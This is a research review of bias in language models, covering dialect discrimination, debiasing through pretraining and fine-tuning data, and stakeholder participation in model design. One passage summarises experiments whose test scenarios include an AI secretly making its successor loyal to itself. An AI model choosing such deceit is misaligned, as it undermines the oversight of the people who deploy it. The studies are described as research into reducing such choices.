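Dialect bias is the best-known bias that survived post-training. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues adapted an experiment in which linguists play recordings in different dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. They had language models complete sentences such as "A person who says [tweet] is", where the tweet was in either African American Language or Standard American English.

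The models associated the African American tweets with more negative traits, such as being lazy or dirty. They also gave the tweets' writers less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in imaginary trials. Yet when the researchers mentioned African Americans explicitly, the models' descriptions were relatively positive. According to Haq and Saldías, this gap was especially large in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Using larger models did not solve the problem either.

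Those models are now old, but newer ones have similar biases. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about short texts that had the same content in both dialects. The table shows how much more or less often the models answered "yes" for the African American Language versions, in percentage points.

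| Judgment | Average difference | Models with a difference in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional in tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The largest difference is in tone, but many people would call a text in dialect informal without thinking less of the writer. Judging the writer to be less intelligent or hireable is more troubling because it is harder to defend when the content is the same. Törnberg constructed only 15 pairs of introductions, by inserting known features of the dialect, so the exact figures may not apply to text that people actually write.

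In another experiment, Törnberg changed only the name in a short biography. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average. Törnberg suspects that developers have corrected for the discrimination auditors usually look for. A lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily" on the same biography is easier to spot than a penalty for dialect. The guess is reasonable and fits the feedback formula, but Törnberg didn't test the models before post-training. The same models still rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6 points.

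Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 real tweets in African American Language, each with a version in Standard American English. Three assistants, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, rated both versions from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The researchers calculated the effect by dividing the average difference between the two versions' ratings by the standard deviation of those differences, so an average difference of 0.3 points with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives an effect of 0.6.

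When the models rated tweets one at a time, most effects were small to moderate. The effect on ratings of articulateness was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models, in favour of the standard version. When the models were given both versions together, DeepSeek's effects grew by 52% on average, though the increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama. This growth is worrying because an employer using a model to rank applicants would have it compare them.

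Kondapally and colleagues then applied the idea behind counterfactual data augmentation to dialect. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in African American English the score it had originally given the standard English version. The difference between dialects shrank for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but the results were less reliable when it compared them. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, while its results section reports that the differences for both grew. The mixed result is discouraging because the method targeted exactly the bias that the researchers measured and used thousands of matched examples.

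Similar findings were still appearing in November 2026. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) reports that Dalhousie University researchers found stereotypes about different English dialects. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a University of Washington study of spoken English, in which models from Google and OpenAI scored American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script.

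### When the later data matters more

Older work on classifiers seems to contradict all this. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the masked model RoBERTa for two tasks: identifying people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, and detecting toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They altered the bias in the pretrained model and checked whether the finished classifier became fairer.

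Removing gender bias from RoBERTa's word representations before training the classifier hardly made it fairer. It recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones with or without the correction. Steed and colleagues also used statistics to compare the effects of bias in the pretrained model and the share of women in the biographies. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by as much as their correction had for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in how often the classifier recognised women relative to men. When the share of women among an occupation's biographies was 10% higher, that ratio was 6.5% higher.

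A classifier trained on the biographies with no pretraining was less accurate than the pretrained version, at 80% instead of 86%, but its bias across occupations was almost the same, with a correlation of 0.93. The biographies alone were therefore enough to teach it the bias.

Even so, a developer may not be able to fix bias by balancing the later data. When Steed and colleagues removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, the pretrained classifier's bias stayed almost the same. In the other task, they deleted every comment that mentioned groups such as gay people, which removed the old pattern of bias only in the classifier without pretraining. The pretrained classifier labelled the word "gay" by itself as toxic, probably because it had learned from web text that people use the word as an insult.

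Either pretraining or fine-tuning could therefore be enough to produce an unfair classifier, and cleaning up the data for only one of them did little. This explains how one group of researchers can find that pretraining hardly matters and another that it matters most. If the same prejudice is in both datasets, the model can still learn it from one after it is removed from the other. The finding may not carry over to assistants, though. RoBERTa was fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of examples of a single narrow task, and Steed and colleagues warn that their results may not apply beyond classification.

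### Asking a model to be fair

Instructions in the prompt can change some biased answers without further training. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions from BBQ and asked them not to rely on stereotypes. The request reduced bias in models with about 22 billion parameters or more, and it generally worked better in larger models and with more training on human feedback. They also asked models whether to admit students to a law course. With the added instructions, the largest model could go from discriminating against Black students to discriminating in their favour.

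An instruction doesn't change the model's parameters, so the associations behind the biased answers must still be there. But the model must also have learned what people mean by a stereotype, or it couldn't follow the instruction. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Resnik's argument, that a model learning from text cannot separate harmful patterns from harmless ones. It also suggests that feedback training makes models better at using the distinction when someone asks them to.

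The method works less well for dialect. Kondapally and colleagues told their models to rate both versions of a tweet fairly. This reduced bias when the models compared the two versions, and it reduced bias for several traits when the models rated each version separately. It sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but the results varied with the wording of the instruction and from one run to the next. An employer would also have to know that dialect was a problem before asking the model to ignore it.

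### Associations, answers and decisions

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things: associations, answers and decisions. An association is a model's preference for one wording over another, as in the sentence pairs. An answer is its response to a question, and a decision is its choice of who gets something, such as a job or a place on a shortlist.

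Associations appear to change least in ordinary post-training. The OLMo 2 assistant had the same stereotype score as the pretrained model, and activation patching showed that the same words and layers were involved before and after post-training. Answers change more easily. According to Haq and Saldías, Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 showed little or no bias on BBQ but significant bias on tests that didn't mention the subject directly. Itzhak and colleagues measured cognitive biases mostly through choices in imaginary business situations, so it is not surprising that fine-tuning visibly affected them, although pretraining had a larger effect.

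Decisions are harder to predict from either. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested associations and decisions in the same ten models, including GPT-5 Mini. They took 350 Wikipedia texts in dialects such as Bavarian and translated them into standard German. In the association test, a model saw both versions of a text and assigned adjectives such as "scholarly" or "illiterate" to the two writers. In the decision test, it made choices such as which writer should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker.

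All ten models were biased against dialect speakers in both tests, but the tests didn't always agree. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendly, and the models' decisions followed this stereotype. In the association test, however, the models' adjectives described dialect speakers as unfriendly, so someone who had run only that test would have got the direction of the decisions wrong.

Bui and colleagues also found more bias when they told the model that a person writes in dialect than when they showed it the dialect. Kondapally and colleagues found the same in two of their models when the tweets appeared side by side. Hofmann and colleagues had found less bias when they named the group openly, but that group was African Americans. Post-training may have taught models to be careful about race but not about the words "Bavarian dialect". If so, models don't have a general rule against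 judging people by their group, and developers would have to cover each group and each way of indicating it in post-training.

The same models could favour Black names and penalise African American Language when judging who was hireable. Both judgments concern the same decision, so the difference must depend on the cue, a name or a dialect, rather than on whether an association or a decision was measured. Later training seems to change decisions when its data or raters deal with the relevant cue, and to leave the patterns from pretraining in place otherwise. None of these studies measured associations, answers and decisions in one model both before and after post-training, which would test this directly.

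## Training a new model on different data from the start

A developer who trains a new model can change the training text before the model has learned any associations from it. Several research groups have tried this with small models. Others changed the text partway through pretraining, which takes less compute. If late changes work as well as early ones, developers have little reason to train a new model from the start.

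### Swapping pronouns late in pretraining

The Pythia models suit such experiments because their developers published the training text and its exact order. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) started from saved copies of four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated the last 21 billion of their 300 billion training tokens, changing only masculine pronouns to feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also repeated the last 63 billion tokens this way.

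The researchers measured bias with the gender pairs from CrowS-Pairs and with WinoBias, a test about pronouns and jobs. In one WinoBias item, a mover greets a librarian, and the model has to choose "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1, and one that chooses at random scores 0.5.

Bias fell on both CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias at every model size. On CrowS-Pairs, it fell most in the larger models, which had been more biased to begin with. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. The models' language ability, measured with LAMBADA, hardly changed.

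This is good evidence that bias learned early in pretraining is not permanent. The models had already trained on about 280 billion tokens with the original pronouns. Their corpus contained only 207 billion tokens, so they were on their second pass through it when the swaps began, and the swapped pronouns contradicted passages from the first pass.

However, this experiment removed masculine pronouns instead of balancing them. A model that always answered "her" would score about 0.5 on an even mix of jobs, so some of the WinoBias improvement may come from a general preference for feminine pronouns. Such a preference explains the CrowS-Pairs result less well. Most CrowS-Pairs pairs put the stereotype in the sentence about the disadvantaged group, and if the gender pairs do too, a preference for feminine words would have raised the score. Biderman and colleagues also had only one run of each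 model, because training the whole family with 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million.

### Rewriting the whole corpus

In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) changed the text from the first step of training. They paid 524 crowdworkers to help produce 98,583 examples of passages rewritten to be about someone of a different gender, race or age. They then trained a model to rewrite passages in the same way, and it made fewer mistakes than word lists do. In a sentence about a woman kissing "her friends cheek", the model wrote "his friends cheek", while one older tool wrote "him friends cheek".

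They used this model to rewrite RoBERTa's training corpus, changing one randomly chosen reference to a person or group in each stretch of 256 tokens. They then trained FairBERTa, which has the same design as RoBERTa, on the rewritten text. One version used 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia, and another used the full 160 gigabytes.

In the table, the HolisticBias figure is the percentage of pairs of descriptions, such as two words for ethnic groups, that the model treats significantly differently in otherwise identical sentences. The association test figure is the percentage of tests that showed a significant link between groups and qualities. Lower is better for both, while CrowS-Pairs scores should be near 50.

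| | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, HolisticBias | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| Gender, CrowS-Pairs | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Race, HolisticBias | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| Race, CrowS-Pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| Age, HolisticBias | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Age, CrowS-Pairs | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |
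| Association tests | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |

Every gender score improved, but the results for race and age were mixed. The age scores are all multiples of 1/87, so the test apparently used 87 pairs, and the rise from 50.6 to 63.2 reflects a net change in only 11 of them. The comparison is also better controlled for the smaller corpus. For the larger one, Qian and colleagues used the RoBERTa model that another team had already published, so the models may have differed in more than their training text.

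They then fine-tuned the models for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, and counted how often a prediction changed when the text was about a different kind of person. Some of the fine-tuning data was rewritten too, which allows a comparison between early and late changes:

| Text rewritten for | 16 GB models | 160 GB models |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 4.75% | 4.66% |
| Pretraining only | 4.25% | 3.57% |
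| Fine-tuning only | 4.08% | 3.23% |
| Both stages | 3.39% | 3.19% |

Rewriting only the fine-tuning data helped slightly more than rewriting the entire pretraining corpus and took far less work. Doing both was clearly best only for the smaller corpus. These tasks are narrow, and the researchers used the same rewriting model to make the test and the training data, which could inflate the scores of models trained on its output.

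The rewriting weakened harmless associations as well as harmful ones, and it turned Queen Victoria into an unmarried King Victor. Qian and colleagues accept these effects for research but warn against using the method where facts about real people matter.

### Small models with better controls

Full-size experiments are expensive, so *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) used models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. The text includes speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Each model took about 30 hours of computing on one graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, so the researchers could train extra models as controls.

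One study trained a model on a corpus with a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the corpus 59% larger. As a control, it trained another model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated. It compared the models over the same number of training steps, using an average of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores. The swapped copies clearly reduced bias, while the random duplicates reduced it only slightly. Four runs of the swapped version with different seeds gave similar results. This is much stronger evidence than most of the fine-tuning studies offer, because they lacked such a control.

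Trhlik and colleagues also tested two ways of handling the 3.39% of sentences that classifiers flagged as toxic or hateful. Deleting them reduced bias significantly, and deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not have the same effect. Having Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences politely reduced bias surprisingly little. The researchers suspect that Llama introduced biases of its own.

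Li and colleagues found that adding text from 4chan made a model less toxic, but only after correction. Without correction, their models also got worse with more abusive text. Trhlik and colleagues didn't correct their models, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. A developer who plans careful post-training may therefore have a reason to keep some text that would otherwise be better deleted.

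BabyLMs are too weak to answer questions reliably, so these results concern only sentence probabilities. The paper argues that BabyLM results predict how BERT would respond, because several other debiasing methods had similar effects on both, with a correlation of 0.98. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the statistical technique behind it weights the measurements to make the correlation as high as possible, and the researchers compared only a handful of debiasing methods. They recommend testing promising results on larger models.

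### Early changes against late ones

The pronoun swap in Pythia worked late in pretraining, while Zheng and colleagues found that deleting text about a group had a much larger effect on GPT-2 before the model had learned from the original text. This is probably because a model unlearns an association only when new text contradicts it, not when text is left out, which is the explanation Görge and colleagues gave for their own results.

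Recent experiments on other learned dispositions fit this explanation. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues asked whether AI systems behave badly partly because so much text says that they do. Such text is like a stereotype that the model applies to itself. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and gave them two-option scenarios, such as whether an AI should secretly make its successor loyal to itself.

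Adding examples of good behavior to the training data reduced bad choices much more than removing text about AI did. The ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Keeping that text and adding artificial documents (about 1% of the data) in which AI systems faced similar choices and behaved well lowered it to 9%. The added documents also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on questions about scenarios they did not cover.

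Tice and colleagues also varied when the model saw the good examples. One model saw them throughout training, and another saw about a tenth as many, only in an extra billion tokens at the end. After the same post-training, the first model chose the bad option 13.2% of the time and the second 15.2%. Before post-training, the late examples had the larger effect. Each version was trained only once, so the two-point difference may be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that a developer can get most of the benefit without training a new model from the start.

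Stereotypes about women or Muslims may be harder to change. They appear in far more kinds of text than stories about AI systems choosing between loyalty and deceit, so 1% of new text might have less effect.

Introducing safety material early in pretraining doesn't always help. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful web pages to explain the danger and added examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests. They introduced this material at the start of pretraining, 20% of the way through, 60% of the way through, or never. The models were trained only on safe text unless and until this material was introduced.

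With standard text generation, the pretrained models that started on this material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Starting at the beginning worked best with a search method that drops possible answers when the model predicts that a marker for harmful content will come next. That method depends on the model identifying harmful content precisely, an ability that early training on the material seems to provide. Models that started later also received less of the material, so the effects of timing and amount are hard to separate, though more material did not consistently make models safer.

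Post-training may undo whatever a developer does in pretraining. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained an existing model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of text about a fictional charter for sending out trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the highest profit always pointed to the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That share fell to 13% when 164 of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit over the charter, although the model still endorsed the charter as much as before in conversation.

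In the study by Tice and colleagues, by contrast, the effect of the good examples mostly survived. Their post-training data covered misuse and toxic content but largely left out deceit by AI systems, so it did little to weaken that effect. A disposition from pretraining seems to last unless later data contradicts it. Much the same was true of biases that human feedback does not address. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), which studied a model trained on text about compassion for animals, likewise reports that the kind of post-training affected how much of this value survived.

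A developer who retrained a model on balanced text would also have to check the post-training data, because a few skewed examples might bring a bias back. The danger is probably smaller than in the charter experiment, where the rules were arbitrary and the model had learned them from a small amount of text. A new model would see balanced portrayals of men and women throughout pretraining.

### More languages and local values

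Besides changing how a corpus portrays groups, developers can make it more diverse by including more languages. Biderman and colleagues note in their position paper on training that, where developers describe their data, it is often at least 90% English. They also cite evidence that the same training procedure works better for some languages than for others.

Apertus is a Swiss attempt to build a broader model. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an open model for "global language environments". Its core team came from two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre was also involved.

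Developers have had practical reasons to stay with English. Biderman and colleagues, who trained the Pythia models, considered multilingual text but decided they couldn't vet it properly, because large multilingual collections were often of doubtful quality. Another reason was the belief that learning many languages makes a model worse at each of them. They found little sign of this when they compared their English models with BLOOM, an open multilingual model. BLOOM did worse on three tests of English but apparently not on five others.

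That comparison concerns ability, and a model that writes fluent Swahili may have learned little about what people in Kenya or Tanzania value. If its Swahili text consists largely of translated American articles, it will learn American assumptions along with Swahili vocabulary. Countries with different norms can also share a language. In the tests of everyday norms described earlier, asking in Arabic did not help models predict how Algeria and Saudi Arabia differ. More Arabic text wouldn't necessarily fix this unless the model could identify which country each text came from.

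In the same tests, asking in the local language helped Gemini 3.1 Pro somewhat and Claude Opus 4.6 much more, which gives some reason for optimism. It is unclear whether their training data explains the difference. To find out, researchers would have to train one model mostly on English and an otherwise identical one on many languages, then compare both models' answers with surveys from each country. They would also need to train a third version on translations of the English text, to separate the effect of the language itself from the effect of what people write in it.

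### How more data can add bias

RoBERTa's two versions show that more varied text can fail to reduce bias. The larger corpus was ten times the size of the smaller one and went beyond books and Wikipedia, but the model trained on it was more biased on five of the seven measures in the table above. The two FairBERTa models, in their case trained by the same team, show a similar pattern on HolisticBias, where the gender figure rose from 19.9% to 35.7%.

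One likely reason is that new sources can contain more toxic text. Trhlik and colleagues compared the BabyLM text with a reconstruction of the books and Wikipedia articles used to train BERT. Although the BabyLM text is meant to resemble what children hear and read, 3.12% of its sentences were toxic, compared with 0.95% in the BERT reconstruction. It also mentioned men twice as often as women, compared with 1.4 times as often in the reconstruction. Filtering can remove some of the toxic text, but many filters also remove minority dialects, as described earlier. A larger collection can therefore have a smaller share of some groups' own writing.

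Training on generated text is another risk. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) trained models on such text over several rounds, with human text alone as a comparison, and reports that bias grew. This helps to answer whether a second model learns the first one's bias, which studies of generated stories had left open.

A model's size and design also affect its bias. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021) reviews early evidence that larger versions of GPT-2 had more gender bias, and that distilled models (small models trained to imitate large ones) amplified the bias of the originals. In machine translation, systems with separate components for each language were less biased than systems that shared them, because they kept more information about gender.

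Trhlik and colleagues also found that better language models tended to be more biased, with a correlation of 0.75 across 16 standard models and 0.83 across nine BabyLMs. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a model that has learned very little has no stereotypes to express. A new corpus could therefore appear to reduce bias only because it produced a worse model, so any comparison also has to measure the models' language ability.

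Larger models are better in some ways, since greater ability can help them avoid relying on crude associations. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) cites tests of whether models use superficial shortcuts when judging if one sentence follows from another. The largest BERT was 23 percentage points more accurate than the smallest, and RoBERTa, trained on more data, beat a BERT of similar size by 19%. The paper's own experiments with BERT suggest that the choice of pretraining data matters more as models grow, so a developer can't assume that a corpus that worked for a small model will work for a large one.

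### What a convincing test would need

For a convincing test, researchers would train the same model from scratch on two versions of a corpus that differ in one planned way, such as how they portray women at work. Both versions would need the same amount of text, and both models would need the same post-training. Researchers would then compare the models' sentence probabilities, answers and decisions, and check whether the change had made either model less capable.

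They would also need several seeds. Among the ten Pythia models that Yahia and colleagues scored, which differed only in their seed, CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Two single models could easily differ by 1.96 × √2 × 1.2 ≈ 3.3 points by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2 points, researchers would need

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2² ÷ 2² ≈ 6

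models for each version of the corpus, or about twelve in all. The calculation assumes that other models vary as much as these did, and it applies to the overall score. Scores for single categories vary more, so they would need more models.

Existing work has most of these elements, but not in the same experiment:

| | Text changed from the start | Main change repeated with several seeds | What the researchers measured |
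|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia pronoun swap | No | No | Sentence probabilities, choice of pronoun |
| FairBERTa | Yes | No | Sentence probabilities, classification |
| BabyLM gender swaps | Yes | Yes, four | Sentence probabilities |
| Zheng and colleagues | Yes | No | Sentence probabilities |
| Tice and colleagues | Yes | No | Choices before and after post-training, not about social groups |

The BabyLM experiment has the best design, but its models are too limited to show how an assistant would treat people. Tice and colleagues used models large enough to become simple assistants and followed them through post-training, but studied a different disposition. Repeating the BabyLM experiment with models of that size would show whether balanced pretraining text changes decisions about people. A third version, with balanced text only in the last part of pretraining, would show how much of any benefit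 requires training from the start.

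## What stakeholders could decide, and at which stage

In the retraining experiments, researchers decided which groups to balance and what a fair portrayal of them would be. A developer building a new model could share such decisions with stakeholders, meaning anyone who is affected by the model or contributes to it. Examples include job applicants whose applications a model ranks and novelists whose books are used to train it. Whether involving stakeholders would reduce bias depends on which decisions they take part in and whether the developer has to act on what they say.

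### Ten decisions in building a model

*Towards Effective and Inclusive AI* (Cao, 2024) finds that gender bias can enter through the definition of the task, the data, the labels people add, the design of the model, the tests, and feedback loops. Stakeholders could therefore contribute long before a model is finished.

| Decision | People affected | What their input could change |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | People the model would serve or judge | Whether to build it, and for which tasks |
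| Sources | People who wrote the text or appear in it | Which books, archives and broadcasts to include |
| Consent | Authors, artists, communities with shared records | Whether developers may use the material, and for what payment |
| Filters | Speakers of dialects, people who use words on blocked lists | Which texts count as bad or harmful |
| Languages | Speakers of languages with little text online | Which languages to include, and how to split their words into tokens |
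| Feedback | People whose speech or customs the answers concern | Who rates answers, and what the raters see |
| Rules of conduct | Users and the people they ask about | What the model should do when fairness conflicts with another aim |
| Tests | Groups that existing tests leave out | Which harms to measure, and what result is good enough |
| Release | Anyone exposed to the model's errors | Where people may use the model, and with what restrictions |
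| Redress | People the model has treated wrongly | How a complaint leads to a correction |

Better data can't resolve objections to a model's purpose. For example, balancing the training text does not answer applicants who object to any model ranking them. A model can also fit its developers' idea of a task better than its users'. Cao found significant gaps of this kind in tools for volunteer moderators of online forums and for blind people asking questions about images.

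Stakeholders who advise on sources could add material that no web search would find. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) points out that scraping the web leaves out groups with limited or no internet access, who make up 37% of the world's population. It also notes that some cultural knowledge isn't in digital form. To include that knowledge, a developer would have to work with the people who have it.

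Asking for consent may make a corpus less diverse, because a community can refuse to let its recordings be used, and the corpus may then contain less of its language. A developer who wants the most diverse corpus possible therefore has a reason not to ask. That is a poor reason to ignore the community's wishes, but it means that the aims of participation and diverse data sometimes conflict.

Speakers of African American Language could tell a developer which ordinary words a blocked-word list wrongly treats as offensive. Speakers of a small language could spot machine translations in text presented as written in their language. But adding their language wouldn't protect them from other people's prejudices, since Cao also found that multilingual models carry stereotypes from one language into another.

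The people who label data are also a narrow group. Mihalcea and colleagues cite a 2018 study of Mechanical Turk, a website where researchers hire people for small tasks, which found that 75% of its workers were in the United States and 16% in India. Raters hired elsewhere would bring in other judgments, but they too would miss patterns that appear only across many answers. Testers could find these patterns if the affected groups told them what to look for. Mihalcea and colleagues give the example of a developer who brings a teaching tool to Indian villages after testing it with measures of individual achievement, although the villagers value learning together.

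Some of these decisions are much easier to reverse than others. A developer can rewrite the rules of conduct or hire new raters for the next round of post-training, but can't simply delete a book from a finished model. The SILO design partly solves this by keeping sensitive or copyrighted text in a separate store that the model uses only when it answers, so the owners can withdraw their text without any retraining. For ordinary models, people who want a say over sources, consent, filters or languages need to have it before pretraining starts.

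### From consultation to ownership

Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, offer a framework for judging how much influence participants really have. It has four modes, which a decision about filtering dialect can illustrate:

- **Consult:** the developer asks speakers which sample texts they consider well written, then designs the filter alone.
- **Include:** speakers discuss particular design choices with the developer, such as which words to block.
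- **Collaborate:** speakers and the developer work out the possible filters together.
- **Own:** speakers shape the whole project, including whether it uses their dialect at all.

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) applied this framework to existing projects, asking why people took part, who they were, how they took part and what they could affect. They classified ordinary learning from human feedback as consultation on all four questions, because raters choose between answers by criteria that the developer has set.

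Suresh and colleagues rate inviting the public to write rules higher on the first two counts, as inclusion, but still as consultation on the other two, because participants vote or comment for a short time and have no guarantee that the model will change. Red teaming, in which outside experts try to make a model fail, fell between the two modes. Experts may discuss findings at length with the developer, but the developer decides what to do about them.

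The modes measure how much power stakeholders have, not how biased the model is. A community that owned a model could still train it to be prejudiced against the community's neighbours or some of its own members. Ownership makes it harder for a developer to ignore the community's complaints, but the model would need the same bias tests as any other.

### The participatory ceiling

Suresh and colleagues argue that general-purpose foundation models have a participatory ceiling, an inherent limit on how far affected communities can shape them directly. They give two reasons.

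One barrier is that developers lack reasons to share control. A few large companies own most leading models and answer to their shareholders, and they often avoid legal responsibility for what others do with their products. An advisory board of critics could also embarrass them publicly. Laboratory staff have described similar barriers in interviews.

The other reason is that people contribute best when they know the context. Suresh and colleagues imagine a developer asking a high-school teacher whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. The teacher could say far more about the risks of a particular tutoring tool in their own classroom. A general-purpose model isn't built for one setting, so its developer tends to ask the abstract question.

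Research on rules gives this argument some support. *C3AI* (2025) describes a study by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles about the good of humanity produced a relatively harmless assistant, but specific principles gave finer control over its behaviour. People who know a setting well are more likely to supply specific principles for it.

Still, "inherent" is too strong a word for the first ground, because laws, customers or public funding could change developers' incentives, and some models have no corporate owner. Suresh and colleagues reply that even a university or an open-source project needs a central body to coordinate the work. That is true, but such a body can give others a binding say over some decisions.

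The second ground is strong for rules such as "be respectful" but weaker for the choice of a blocked-word list. A developer makes that choice for the whole model, but it raises a concrete question that speakers of a dialect can answer. The review behind the argument shows how little power participants had been given by 2024, but it cannot by itself establish how much power they could have.

### Shared layers for medicine and other fields

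As an alternative, Suresh and colleagues propose adding a layer between the general model and its uses. They call it the subfloor, after the layer beneath a finished floor. Each field, such as medicine or journalism, would have its own subfloor of shared data, tests, standards and complaint procedures. Charities, unions, local governments or community groups could run it, and individual hospitals or newsrooms would build their tools on top.

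Their clinical example concerns software that listens to an appointment, transcribes it and writes a summary for the patient's record. The software has to understand many accents, keep the medical details right and avoid stereotyping patients. Under the proposal, it would go through these steps:

1. Patient groups collect recordings from their own communities. An organisation in a mostly Black area might collect African American Language, and one for Asian immigrants might collect their accents and idioms.
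2. Each group names the risks it considers most serious. The first might ask Black midwives to help identify harms in maternity care, while the second might choose mental health.
3. The groups pool their recordings, fine-tune a shared speech-to-text model and design regular checks for all the risks they named.
4. Patients and staff at each hospital use the results to decide whether they want the software. If they do, they add checks for their own patients and let individuals opt out.

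Pooling results matters because one clinic sees too few patients from each group to measure errors well. Suppose the software makes a serious mistake in 20% of appointments with speakers of some dialect. A clinic that checks 20 such appointments has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so it could easily miss the problem. Ten clinics that pool their results have 200 appointments and a margin of about 6 points.

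Suresh and colleagues acknowledge an obvious weakness in the proposal, which is that a fine-tuned model inherits the biases of the model it is built on. How serious this is depends on the bias. If the software transcribes a dialect poorly because it was trained on too little of it, more recordings should help. But the model that writes the summary may also describe the patient less favorably because of the dialect, just as the 19 models in Törnberg's tests rated writers lower for theirs. A perfect transcript would not remove that bias, and might even trigger it more often by preserving more of the dialect.

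Recordings alone are unlikely to correct this, because they don't contradict the association between the dialect and low intelligence. Even the matched examples that Kondapally and colleagues used produced mixed results. BiasUnlearn might do better, but a health group could use it only with access to the model's parameters.

A shared layer works better as a way to detect bias and bargain over it than as a substitute for changing the general model. Its checks could compare summaries of the same symptoms described in two dialects. If the summaries differed, hospitals could jointly refuse to use the software until the developer fixed it. Suresh and colleagues propose this kind of pressure for journalism, where one newspaper has little influence over how developers use its articles but a union such as the NewsGuild could negotiate for many.

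It also has drawbacks. The case studies are hypothetical, and nobody has settled who would be liable when a general model, a shared layer and a hospital's tool each contribute to an error. A layer that covered all of medicine could become as remote from patients as the developer is. Some of the work of collecting data would fall to people who already have little time or power.

### Public votes on a model's principles

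Anthropic tested letting the public help write the rules of conduct, using a method called Constitutional AI. The developer writes a list of principles called a constitution. During post-training, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and the assistant learns from these choices. Since the principles are in plain English, people without technical training can help write them.

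For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and geography. Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own after voting on 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 per person, but that is the number of votes per statement.) The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as keeping up with the news, which left 275 statements.

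To choose among these, software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. Each statement then received a score for group-aware consensus:

score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each.

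*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' agreement rates partly addresses this. If everyone in the first group agreed with a statement but only half of the second did, the statement would score 0.5 and fail, even if the first group was much larger.

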